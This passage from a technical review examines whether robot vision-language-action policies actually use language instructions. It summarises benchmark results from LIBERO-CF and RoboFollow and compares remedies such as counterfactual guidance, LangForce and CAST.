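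When the drawer is closed, the policy therefore treats the goal "mushroom out" much like the goal "drawer open", and opens the drawer. The camera then shows an open drawer, a familiar starting point for taking out the mushroom. Task alignment places the language instruction near ψ(mushroom out), so the instruction can start the same sequence. No part of the system lists the steps or chooses a subgoal.

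For this to work, the two goal vectors must be close but distinguishable. If they were identical, a robot facing an open drawer could not tell whether to stop or reach inside. The method also assumes that the robot can tell from the camera image how much of the task is done, so it doesn't help when the mushroom has to go back into the drawer.

Myers and colleagues prove a bound on the errors from this kind of composition. If the new tasks are α times as long as those in training, the average action error rises by at most (α−1)/(2α), plus (α−2)/(2α) when α is greater than 2. The error is the mean squared difference per action dimension, with actions scaled between 0 and 1. For tasks twice as long, the bound on the increase is 0.25, which is weak because a policy that always outputs 0.5 can't have an error above 0.25. The proof also assumes that the policy already acts as if it had inferred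 an intermediate goal, which is much of what needs explaining, so the experiments are better evidence.

### Where TRA worked and where it failed

The robot tests used 13 tasks on a tabletop. Three had a single step. The others combined steps that, according to the team, appear separately in BridgeData V2 but not together. Averaging the paper's scores for each task gives these success rates with language instructions:

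| Kind of task | TRA | TRA without time alignment | Plain behaviour cloning | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, such as closing a drawer | 73% | 53% | 47% | 47% |
| Similar steps, such as moving several spoons | 90% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Several objects under one description, such as "the food items" | 83% | 0% | 33% | 43% |
| Dependent or ordered steps, such as opening a drawer and emptying it | 60% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

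The difference on single steps was not statistically significant, so TRA's advantage was mainly in combining steps. The version in the second column is the most direct test of time alignment, since it lacks only that loss. But it did worse than plain behaviour cloning on three of the four kinds of task, which suggests that task alignment alone was harmful or poorly tuned. The gap between TRA and plain behaviour cloning is therefore a safer estimate of the benefit, and it is still large. Each task had only five to ten trials, with five for the baselines.

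The other baselines were Octo, a general robot policy trained on a larger dataset, and advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline reinforcement-learning method that gives more weight to actions that seem to bring the goal closer. AWR often stopped after moving one object. Adding its weighting to TRA made no significant difference.

One of the ordered tasks was to put corn on a plate and then sushi in a pot. The sushi can go in the pot before the corn is moved, and both orders leave the same final scene. TRA's 70% success rate on this task is therefore weak evidence of whether it understood "then".

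TRA's failures on the robot were mostly physical. It sometimes closed the gripper too early or let go too late, which Myers and colleagues attribute to poor depth perception. Like CLASP, TRA predicts a single typical action, so it struggles when demonstrations reach the same goal in different ways. TRA helped less when plain behaviour cloning couldn't do the task at all.

Myers and colleagues tested TRA in simulation on OGBench, which gives goals as states and includes no language. Its "stitch" datasets contain only short journeys through a maze, while the tests require longer ones. Compared with behaviour cloning, TRA raised success from 45.5% to 60.7% for a four-legged robot in a medium-sized maze, and from 29.0% to 46.1% for a humanoid. In the large mazes it reached only 12.8% and 8.6%. It lowered success from 24.5% to 17.0% in a task where the four-legged robot has to move a ball.

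Offline reinforcement learning far outperformed TRA on two other datasets, which don't specifically test joining short recordings. The best such method scored 82.8% in a large maze, against TRA's 35.4%. On a task with a single cube, the scores were 99.3% and 9.2%. TRA therefore can't replace reinforcement learning in general, although it handled combined steps well on the real robot.

Lawson and colleagues ran TRA again on OGBench and got a less favourable result. Across eight environments it averaged 27%, compared with 26% for plain behaviour cloning. On the three that use images it averaged 28%, compared with 34% for behaviour cloning. They suspect that the negative pairs used in training are the cause. A closed drawer in one recording and a removed mushroom in another can only be paired as negatives, so the loss pushes apart two states that the policy needs to connect.

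Their own method, BYOL-γ, predicts the vector of a later state without using negative examples. It averaged 35% overall and 37% with images. In a giant maze, no method, including BYOL-γ, could fully reach the farthest goals, which require joining about eight recordings.

### Building long tasks from labelled parts

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) instead writes down the structure of the task explicitly. The system first trains a classifier to recognise basic facts, such as "the red box is lifted" or "the left drawer is open". A person then combines these facts into a reward machine, a small diagram of the stages of a task. Finally, the agent practises the task by reinforcement learning, with rewards from the classifier and the reward machine.

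For "pick up the red box, then the blue box, then the green box", the diagram has one stage for each box still to be picked up and a final stage. When the classifier detects that the red box is lifted, the machine moves to the next stage. The policy π(a|s,u) receives both the state s and the current stage u. The policy could therefore put the mushroom back and stop, because the two identical scenes would belong to different stages.

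An agent that moves at random will almost never lift a box, so it also needs rewards for getting closer. The system estimates from the recordings how near each state is to making each fact true, and how near to making it false. It then approximates the value of the current situation as

V(s,u) ≈ max [ V_c(s) · (r + γv(u′)) ].

The maximum is over the possible next stages u′. V_c(s) measures progress towards the condition c for reaching that stage, r is the reward for reaching it, and v(u′) is a rough value for what comes after. If V_c is 0.6, r is 0, v is 0.5 and γ is close to 1, the estimate is about 0.3. As the gripper approaches the red box, V_c rises, and the agent receives a small reward for the increase.

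Conditions can combine facts with "or" or "and". The system takes the larger of the two progress estimates for "or" and the smaller for "and". This is only an approximation. For example, a box can't be in the left drawer and the right drawer at once, but the smaller estimate may still be well above zero.

The main test used a simulated robot, two drawers and three boxes. The agent was trained on 350 recordings of the robot under manual control, none of which involved deliberately handling more than one box. Li and colleagues report that the agent still learned to pick up all three boxes in order, and did so every time. It succeeded 61% of the time at finding and lifting the green box, which might be in a closed drawer. Without the rewards for progress, it never succeeded at either task.

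Two baselines that imitated the recordings also scored zero, but they had no chance to practise. A third baseline is a fairer comparison. It learned to predict rewards for whole tasks and then practised using those predictions, but it also scored zero because it learned to earn high predicted rewards without doing the tasks. This supports learning the parts separately.

The method needs more than the 350 recordings. A hand-written program labelled each of the 11 facts at every moment in them. The robot received the positions of objects as numbers, so it didn't have to recognise anything in an image. Each new task also took 15 to 20 million steps of practice. At five steps per second, the speed of TRA's robot, 15 million steps would take about 35 days without a break, whereas TRA attempts a new combination immediately.

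Only the first step uses ordinary language. Li and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to turn English descriptions into reward machines for four tasks in a grid world. The o3 model was right in all five attempts at each task. GPT-4o was right every time on three tasks, but got a single transition wrong in every attempt at the most complex one. The descriptions were much more explicit than a normal request, since they stated when to give a reward and when to end the episode. The translation also works only if the vocabulary already covers the request. To follow an instruction about a mushroom, the robot would first need recordings with labels for facts about mushrooms.

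## New instructions in a familiar scene: LIBERO-CF

A simple way to look for a vision shortcut is to remove the instruction and see what the robot can still do. Fang, Feng and colleagues did this in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) with three VLAs that their developers had fine-tuned on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, still succeeded in 69.1% of trials, and π0.5 in 51.7%. Both score about 97% with the instruction.

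### What LIBERO can measure

LIBERO is a 2023 benchmark for studying how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. It has since become a standard test for VLAs, usually as four suites of ten tasks each. According to *Harness VLA* (2026), the Spatial suite varies spatial relations, Object varies the object to pick up, Goal varies what to do in related scenes, and LIBERO-10, often called Long, has longer tasks. The table gives success rates without an instruction.

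| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | Average with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 97.1% |
| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% | 96.9% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 94.2% |

The Goal scores are so low because that suite's ten tasks share one scene. Without an instruction, a policy has no information about whether the bowl should go in the drawer or on the stove. If it always carried out the same task perfectly, it would score 10%.

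In the pilot study by Lian and colleagues, a VLA did nearly as well on RoboCasa without instructions as with them. The vision-only model was also trained without instructions, so its score shows how much of the task the scene reveals. The models that Fang and colleagues tested, by contrast, had been trained with instructions and could often succeed without them. Neither result shows that a policy will ignore an instruction when it gets one. π0's low score may mean that it depends more on language than the others, or just that an empty instruction is an unusual input that disrupts it.

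LIBERO's ordinary scores are even weaker evidence of how a model uses language. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 99.2% for the best version of the Qwen team's VLA. A version without large-scale robot pretraining scored 98.2%, slightly above the 97.6% the report lists for π0.5. The report concludes that a model can score this well by memorising patterns, because training and test tasks come from the same distribution.

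### A different task in the same scene

Fang and colleagues therefore built LIBERO-CF (the letters stand for "counterfactual"). It keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but gives the robot other instructions that it could carry out there. It has four suites:

- CF-Spatial has 15 tasks with objects that were only background in the original task.
- CF-Object has 10 tasks that name a different target object.
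- CF-Long has 10 longer tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that do not appear in the fine-tuning data.

The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the target object, and the success rate is the share in which the robot completes the task. Fang and colleagues calculate both rates for the requested task (the "faithful" score) and for the task that went with the scene in training (the "biased" score). The two grounding rates can add up to more than 100% because the gripper may touch both tasks' target objects in one trial.

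| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the trained object | Completed the requested task | Completed the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

All four policies completed the old task far more often than the instructed one. OpenVLA-OFT hardly responded to the change. Removing the instruction had eliminated most of π0's successes, but on average π0 followed new instructions no better than π0.5 did. The instruction-removal test is therefore a poor predictor of how a policy will handle a new instruction.

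π0.5 touched the requested object more than twice as often as it completed the task. Part of that gap is probably a lack of practice, since fine-tuning never showed the robot how to handle that object in that place. The biased score also has a blind spot. It counts only the scene's old task, so it can miss failures in which the sentence itself selects the wrong movement, which a later section covers.

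To test whether the old target was drawing the robot away, Fang and colleagues removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the instructions the same. The average grounding rate of OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and their average success rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, although OpenVLA-OFT still touched the right object in only 31.9% of trials. At least some of the original failures were therefore not due to a lack of skill. It is less clear whether the old target had a special role, because removing any object leaves fewer wrong ones to reach for. A control that removed a different object would have helped.

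A real robot arm made similar mistakes. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle of three identical cups, and one each for the left and right cups. When they asked for the left cup, the robot picked up the middle one in 8 of 10 trials. In another scene, the robot had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they asked only for the apple, it often added the banana.

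### What Bayes' rule adds

Fang and colleagues describe the problem with Bayes' rule. In the notation used so far, it reads

P(a|s,ℓ) ∝ P(a|s) · P(ℓ|a,s).

The first factor is the probability of an action given only the scene. The second is the probability of the instruction given the scene and that action, so it is higher for actions that fit the instruction.

Suppose that in one kitchen, before taking the instruction into account, a policy has a 0.95 probability of reaching for the towel and a 0.05 probability of reaching for the pot. The instruction "Put the pot next to the microwave" has to favour the pot by more than 19 to 1 to make the pot the more likely target. If it favours the pot by 100 to 1, the probability of reaching for the pot rises to 84%. At 3 to 1, it rises only to 0.15/(0.95 + 0.15), or about 14%. A policy can therefore respond to the instruction and still usually reach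 for the towel.

The rule holds for any probability distribution, so it is not evidence that VLAs compute the two factors separately, or that strong visual habits are a bigger problem for them than weak language understanding. It also doesn't determine the right action for a new instruction. If every demonstration in that kitchen is about the towel, the data contain no request for the pot in this scene, and P(a|s,ℓ) is undefined for that combination. The policy's behaviour then depends on what it learned from other scenes and from pretraining. The rule is mainly useful for suggesting remedies, such as reducing the influence of the first factor or increasing that of the second.

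### Guidance while the robot is running

Counterfactual action guidance (CAG), which Fang and colleagues propose, leaves the trained VLA unchanged. For each short sequence of movements, it works as follows.

1. Predict the movement from the image and the instruction. Call this a_cond.
2. Predict the movement from the image alone. Call this a_uncond.
3. Subtract the second from the first to estimate what the instruction changed.
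4. Scale up that difference and carry out

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond).

Suppose the towel is 4 cm to the left of the gripper and the pot is 4 cm to the right. The policy would move 4 cm left (−4) given only the image, and 1 cm left (−1) when also asked for the pot, so the instruction shifts the movement by +3. Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary prediction of −1. Setting ω = 1.5 gives −4 + 1.5 × 3 = +0.5, so the arm starts to move towards the pot. Setting ω = 3 gives +5, which overshoots the pot by 1 cm.

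The guidance has no effect at any value of ω if the instruction doesn't change the prediction, and it increases the error if the instruction pushes the arm the wrong way. Fang and colleagues found that a large ω makes manipulation less accurate, and settled on 1.5 for π0.5 and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT.

The image-only prediction can come from the same VLA with an empty instruction or from a second model trained without language. For π0.5, the empty instruction raised success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 16.8%, and the second model raised it to 21.7%. Training one model with the text randomly left out, a common method in image generation, lowered success on CF-Spatial from 24.4% to 3.7%, presumably because it taught the policy to act without instructions.

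Guidance was better at preventing the wrong task than at producing the right one. With guidance, the second model, π0.5, completed the old task 24.7 percentage points less often but the requested task only 8.5 points more often. For π0, the old task fell from 45.0% to 25.8%, while the requested task rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%. Guidance also made each prediction take 1.6 to 1.7 times as long, and Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured a 5.8-point drop on LIBERO's original tasks with guidance.

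Fang and colleagues also compared guidance with a few extra demonstrations, using four new tasks on the real robot with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations of each new task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The two remedies work well together. But π0.5 did slightly better with two demonstrations and no guidance than with one demonstration and guidance. Without demonstrations, guidance helped on only one of the four tasks.

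### LangForce: making the training objective use the instruction

Lian and colleagues change the training objective instead. Their method, LangForce, is based on the quantity

log [π(a|s,ℓ) / p(a|s)] = log p(ℓ|a,s) − log p(ℓ|s).

This value is positive when the action makes the instruction easier to guess than it is from the scene alone. If the scene leaves "towel" and "pot" equally likely, and the arm's movement shows which one the instruction named, the value is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the instruction is already certain from the scene, the value is zero.

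The network can't calculate this directly, so training uses a substitute.

1. Add 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to the input. Only the vectors at these positions go to the action module.
2. Run the VLA's backbone on the image, the queries and the instruction, in that order. The backbone reads from left to right, so the queries can use the image but not the instruction.
3. Run it again with the instruction before the queries, so that they can use both.
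4. Train the action module to reproduce the recorded movement from either set of query vectors, with a weight of 0.7 on the run that uses the instruction and 0.3 on the other. The image-only action loss does not update the backbone, which could otherwise learn the shortcut from it.
5. In the image-only run, also train the backbone to predict the instruction that follows the queries, with a weight of 0.1.

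On the robot, only the order from step 3 is needed, so LangForce does not slow it down.

The substitute only loosely approximates the exact quantity. In step 2 the queries depend only on the image, so they can't add any information about the instruction. Training also treats log p(ℓ|s) as fixed, which leaves an ordinary loss for predicting a sentence. And on data with one task per scene, even the exact quantity would average zero. The gains may therefore come partly from keeping the backbone's language abilities in use. Lian and colleagues observed that their baseline could no longer answer plain text questions after robot training, while the LangForce model still could.

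The gains are reasonably consistent. Success rose from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 97.4% to 99.4% on LIBERO's Goal suite. On SimplerEnv, a simulation that differs visually from the training data, it rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the queries without the new objective raised it only to 57.5%, so most of that gain came from the objective.

Two tests on a real arm are more informative about instruction following. The first used four vegetables, with 100 demonstrations for each in the same scene, and successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 trials. In the second, which is closest to what LIBERO-CF tests, the robot had to pick up a red block after training only on green, blue and yellow ones. It succeeded in just 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 for the baseline.

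### CAST: adding other tasks to the same image

The most direct remedy is to train the policy on several instructions for the same image, each paired with its own movement. *CAST* does this without new recordings. Its version for wheeled robots uses the following steps.

1. Cut each recording into short segments and label them with simple commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward", calculated from the robot's movement.
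2. Train a small policy to carry out these commands. It has little reason to ignore them, since each command was derived from the movement it has to predict.
3. At the boundary between two segments, show a vision-language model the image and the existing instructions. Ask it for another instruction that the robot could have followed and for the matching simple command.
4. Have the small policy generate eight steps of movement for that command, and add them to the recording as an alternative ending.
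5. Train a VLA on the original and alternative endings.

For example, if a robot once turned right into a hallway, the model might generate the instruction "go to the door on the left". The VLA then gets the same image with two instructions, each paired with a different movement, so the image alone no longer determines the correct movement.

The paper connects this to mutual information. If c is the simple command, then

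I(a;ℓ|s) ≥ H(c|s) − H(c|ℓ,s).

The right-hand side is zero when each image has one command, and log₂ 4 = 2 bits when each image has four equally common commands, each identified by its instruction. LangForce works with the information already in the dataset, whereas CAST adds information to it.

For navigation, the method produced 86,000 alternative endings. Human judges found only about 70% of the counterfactual labels they checked to be correct. The incorrect ones often described an ending that would probably have led to a collision. Even so, across 27 instructions in three real places, the VLA trained on this data succeeded about twice as often as one trained without the alternative endings. With a robot arm, success also doubled when there were other objects the robot could have picked up. Without such distractors, the two policies did about equally well, as one would expect if the new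 data mainly taught the policy to use the instruction and not to move better.

CAST has no images of what would happen after the alternative ending begins. The policy learns how to start towards the door, but has to learn the rest of the way from other recordings. CAST also needs a small policy that can already perform the new movement.

The three remedies were tested on different tasks with different base models, so their gains can't be ranked directly.

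### Is narrow fine-tuning the cause?

All the VLAs in the LIBERO-CF results were fine-tuned on LIBERO, which has only 40 tasks in its four standard suites. One could object that this narrow training, rather than VLA training in general, causes the failure.

Zhang and Bisk provide the best evidence for this view. They fine-tuned π0.5 on the same LIBERO demonstrations but changed how training updated the weights. According to their table, a lower learning rate alone gave 48.5% success on LIBERO-CF. Fang and colleagues measured 13.2% for the official version. Adding sharpness-aware minimisation raised success to 51.4%. At each step, this method shifts the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss fastest, then uses the slope at that point to update the original weights. This favours solutions that do not depend on very precise weights. On the original LIBERO tasks, success fell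 by little more than one percentage point.

The paper's text gives the gain as 28.7 points, less than its table implies. Even 28.7 points is far more than the 8.5 from guidance, and the gain required no new data. This suggests that π0.5 already had much of the ability it needed and that ordinary fine-tuning suppressed it.

Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Breaking Lock-In*, using 80 to 100 demonstrations per task. When they kept the visual encoder close to its pretrained weights, a robot that had only practised putting a green mug on a plate could do the same with a red or blue mug in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 9 of 20 without this constraint. But a robot trained with only the right-hand cup never picked up the left-hand one under this constraint alone. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials when they added guidance that contrasts the new instruction with the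 trained one, rather than with an empty instruction.

*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) also found that fine-tuning one VLA on a large robot dataset mainly changed its internal associations with movements and only modestly affected those with words. However, *Actions as Language* (2025) argues that learning to produce robot actions often weakens a vision-language model's understanding itself, because robot data differ so much from its pretraining data.

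There is also evidence that broad data can cause the problem. CAST's comparison policy for the robot arm learned from all 60,000 trajectories in the Bridge dataset, yet it still wavered between tasks when several were possible. Ai and colleagues describe the same bias in Physical Intelligence's much larger dataset. The company's robots had often cleared tables by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When asked to do the reverse, π0.7 did significantly better than earlier models, without task-specific fine-tuning. A small benchmark is unlikely to explain the earlier models' difficulty.

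Lian and colleagues offer a weaker argument for the same point. On two large collections of real robot data, their model reached a training loss of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, which they call comparable. But the loss was more than 60% higher without instructions, so the instructions clearly helped the model fit the data.

Pretraining also affects how much damage narrow fine-tuning does. *Qwen-RobotManip* fine-tuned its own model and π0.5 on the same limited set of two-armed tasks, then gave them instructions to do different things in similar scenes. Its model scored 72.2% and π0.5 49.6%. The paper credits its varied robot data and the ordinary vision-language examples mixed into pretraining, though the two models differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

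Gentler fine-tuning removes much of the failure on LIBERO-CF, so the objection is right about how severe the failure is. But a large dataset can have the same weakness if each of its scenes is paired with only one task.

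## Scenes in which only the instruction identifies the task: RoboFollow

If policies learn to ignore instructions because each training scene has only one task, an obvious remedy is to train them on scenes that each allow many tasks. Guo and colleagues built RoboFollow, a simulated benchmark from September 2026, on this principle. A two-armed robot repeatedly sees the same few objects and does different things with them depending on the instruction. Training on such scenes made π0.5 depend on language, but the policy often failed when objects changed places or familiar words appeared in new combinations.

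### How much the scene leaves open

RoboFollow has 75 training tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Four starting scenes have 16 tasks each, one has 7 and one has 4. Guo and colleagues use "scene entropy" for H(T|s), the uncertainty about the task that remains once the scene is known:

H(T|s) = (64/75)·log₂ 16 + (7/75)·log₂ 7 + (4/75)·log₂ 4 = 3.413 + 0.262 + 0.107 = 3.782 bits.

This is about as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tasks. (One copy of the paper lists a fifth scene with 16 tasks, which would make 91 tasks instead of 75.)

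The same calculation gives LIBERO an average of 0.880 bits, with 0 for its Spatial and Object suites, 0.200 for Long and 3.322 for Goal. RoboFollow's training scenes are therefore only slightly more ambiguous than LIBERO's Goal suite, where π0.5 also fails without an instruction. RoboFollow differs more from LIBERO in how it tests a policy after training.

### Four families and four levels

The scenes belong to four families, each with its own kind of instruction.

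| Family | What the instruction specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | Which of several similar blocks to pick up, and sometimes where to put it | "the block to the right of the red ball" |
| Object properties | An object's colour, size, shape or place in a row, and what to do with it | "rightmost cube" |
| Route and orientation | How to carry a coloured slab and which way to turn it | "avoid passing over the red slab" |
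| Logic | Order, negation or a condition | "if A then do B else do C" |

Each family has four levels of test. In the first family, they work like this:

- L0 repeats the training situation. The robot has to pick up the block to the right of the red ball, with everything in its usual place.
- L1 keeps the instruction but changes the layout. The red and green balls trade places, so the phrase now refers to a different block.
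- L2 keeps the layout but recombines familiar words. "The block to the left of the red cylinder" is the same block as in L0, but this description never occurred in training.
- L3 changes both the layout and the instruction.

Every movement that the tests require also occurs in the training data, so a failure should not be due to an unfamiliar movement.

L1 is a counterfactual change because it makes a different movement correct. The L2 example is closer to a nuisance change, but a policy that ignores language can't reliably pass it, because 16 tasks are possible in the scene.

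### Separate scores for intent and execution

Guo and colleagues divide each attempt into up to three stages: reaching the right object, doing what the instruction asks with it, and finishing properly. The intent score measures whether the robot chooses the right object, place, route or branch of a condition, and the execution score measures whether it physically completes each stage. A robot that reaches for the right block and drops it gets credit for intent but loses credit for execution. A robot that first handles the wrong block loses credit even if the final arrangement looks right.

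A fifth of the score depends on how the robot finishes, and the robot loses credit if it continues with actions that nobody requested. A separate completion rate measures how many tasks the robot finishes.

MESA's language following rate counts only completed tasks, so it can't show what a clumsy robot was trying to do. The intent score can, but it gives partial credit, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that the robot understood 30% of its instructions. In the route family, π0.5 scored 30.0% for intent at L2 but completed none of the tasks. It probably got credit for choosing the right slab, then took the wrong route or turned the slab the wrong way.

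### Results for nine policies

The team fine-tuned seven VLAs and two "world action models", which also learn to predict how the scene will change. These are the intent scores for the first family:

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| ACoT-VLA | 100.0% | 8.7% | 60.9% | 48.0% |
| π0 | 98.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 15.7% |
| Fast-WAM (world action model) | 83.1% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 41.9% |
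| Lingbot-VLA | 80.9% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 46.4% |
| X-VLA | 76.7% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 45.7% |
| Motus (world action model) | 73.4% | 11.3% | 26.9% | 29.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 71.4% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 9.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT never learned the training tasks, so its later scores are not very informative. The other eight learned them to varying degrees, but scored much lower at every other level.

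π0.5 had the highest average across all families and levels. Its intent scores show that the difficulty depends on the kind of instruction.

| π0.5 | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| Object properties | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| Route and orientation | 85.0% | 66.9% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Logic | 84.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 22.9% |
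| Average | 92.1% | 56.0% | 38.5% | 36.1% |
| Average with an empty instruction | 14.9% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 12.0% |

The last row shows that π0.5 needed the instruction. Without one, its intent score in the training situation fell from 92.1% to 14.9%, whereas on LIBERO it still completed about half of its tasks. Failures in carrying out the chosen action explain little of the decline from L0 to L3. Over all levels, π0.5 averaged 55.7% for intent and 53.0% for execution, so it usually carried out the action when it chose correctly.

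A small trial with a real robot arm gave a similar result. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts on eight training instructions and in 6 of 40 on eight new ones about the same objects. All six successes came from two of the new instructions, "pick up the blue cube" and "pick up the larger blue object". When told to pick up the red cube, the robot went for the blue one in at least one attempt. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different tasks, but the new set had more simple pick-up tasks, which should have made it easier.

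### Why needing the instruction was not enough

In the first family, all the training demonstrations use one layout, with objects shifted by only a centimetre or two. "The block to the right of the red ball" therefore always means the block in the same spot. A policy can learn this family by memorising one movement for each of the 16 instructions. It needs the instruction to select the right movement, but it doesn't need to locate the red ball.

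High scene entropy therefore rules out the vision shortcut but still leaves room for an instruction-keyed policy.

The L1 results fit this explanation well. Six of the nine policies scored zero in the first family. The training instructions refer to blocks in three places, so a policy that guessed should sometimes have picked the right one. A policy that always returns to the memorised spot would miss every time.

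It may also explain why eight of the nine policies scored higher at L3 than at L1, although L3 changes more. In one L3 instruction, the target is "the block to the right of the green ball". If the green and red balls have swapped places, that block is where "the block to the right of the red ball" was in training. A policy that treats the new phrase as the old one would then reach the correct block by accident.

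Memorised positions cannot fully explain the models' scores. In the object-properties family, π0.5 and π0 both scored 77.5% at L1, so they often followed an object to its new position. X-VLA and Lingbot-VLA scored about 7% on the same test, which suggests that the test was not trivial. But π0.5 scored only 32.4% when the layout stayed the same and the words were recombined, for example when "rightmost cube" became "red cube". It seems to have learned what some whole phrases refer to without learning to combine their parts.

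### Remedies that did not help

Guo and colleagues tried several remedies on the object-properties family, using 800 demonstrations of 16 tasks. They first tested whether the vision-language model was too weak, using 20 questions about the scene, such as the colour of the rightmost cube. PaliGemma, the model π0.5 is built on, answered only 1 correctly. π0.5 answered 2 correctly before fine-tuning and 3 afterwards. Qwen3-VL, a newer model with 4 billion parameters, answered 19 correctly.

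The team then combined Qwen3-VL with GR00T's type of action module, and in some versions also trained it on questions about images to preserve its understanding. They tested LangForce and guidance as well. The intent scores were:

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| π0.5 with guidance, strength 1.2 | 55.9% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| π0.5 with guidance, strength 1.5 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 28.6% | 24.6% |
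| Qwen3-VL with an action module | 67.9% | 6.3% | 31.1% | 14.8% |
| The same, with general image questions | 60.1% | 3.5% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| The same, with questions about these scenes | 68.2% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 0.0% |
| LangForce | 65.1% | 6.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

The model that could answer nearly every question still went to the wrong object, which shows that a model that can identify the red cube will not necessarily move to it when told to. This doesn't prove that a better vision-language model is useless, because π0.5 also had far more robot pretraining.

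Guidance worsened results even at L0. Guo and colleagues point out that in these scenes the policy can only guess the task without an instruction, so a correction based on that guess is mostly noise. LangForce rewards movements that make the instruction easier to infer, but a policy that has memorised one movement per instruction already meets that aim.

Adding demonstrations or rewording instructions also did little for L2, and neither change makes the memorised list fail. Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised π0.5's L2 score from 33.5% to 37.8%. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised L3 from 41.5% to 53.0%, but L2 stayed at about 32%.

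Training on many different layouts would at least keep policies from relying on memorised positions, since the same sentence would then require different movements. The team did not test this, and it is the most important missing experiment, because the failures may be due less to how policies use language than to the single layout they were trained on.

### Red, blue, top and bottom

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (April 2026) found a similar shortcut in a coffee-making task with just two objects, one red and one blue, with one in an upper position and the other in a lower one. The instruction identifies the target by colour or by position. In training, "red" went with a downward movement. The test pairs the colour words with a layout in which the red object is at the top, and the position words with a new layout.

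| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

These are the rates of grasping the correct object, and guessing would give 50%. A single habit, linking each word to an arm movement regardless of the scene, can produce both of GR00T's results, so they don't establish that it understands positions but not colours. "Top" requires an upward movement in either layout, so the habit leads to the correct object. "Red" required a downward movement in training but an upward one in the test, so the same habit sends the arm to the wrong object. A policy that had learned nothing about "red" would have scored much higher than 5%.

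Being-H0.5 mostly went for the upper object regardless of the instruction. π0.5 often stopped early, perhaps because the word and the image conflicted. All the scores are multiples of 5%, which would be consistent with 20 trials each. If so, π0.5's results are hard to distinguish from guessing, but GR00T's are not.

The study froze GR00T's vision-language backbone and trained only the action module and the layers connecting the two. The shortcut therefore arose without damage to the backbone, so protecting a model's pretrained knowledge may not always prevent such shortcuts.

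A second test recombined whole steps. The policies learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink. When told to pack fries and then a drink, they often began with the burger. Success rates were between 40% and 75% on the trained sequences, but fell to 5% for π0.5, 15% for GR00T and 0% for Being-H0.5 on the new one. Every demonstration had started with the burger, so the policies had never needed the instruction to choose the first step.

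The study attributes such failures partly to the small models and low-resolution images that robots need for fast control. In its tests, reducing a vision-language model from 8 billion to 2 billion parameters lowered a spatial-understanding score from 27.5 to 6.0. These constraints may well worsen the failures, but they cannot fully explain them, since Qwen3-VL interpreted RoboFollow's scenes correctly and its robot version still failed.

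### Broader data and richer prompts

Both studies fine-tuned their policies on small sets of simulated tasks. Perhaps a policy memorises when it has only 3,750 demonstrations from a handful of scenes, and more varied data would prevent it. Guo and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out.

Experiments with π0.5 give some evidence that more varied training data helps a robot follow instructions. Physical Intelligence trained versions of the model without parts of its data and measured how often each followed familiar kinds of instructions. The full model followed them 86% of the time. The rate fell to 74% without data from other types of robot, and to 66% without data from non-mobile robots placed in many other homes. Removing images and text from the web made no difference on this test. Each removal made the training data smaller as well as less varied, so the two effects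 are hard to separate.

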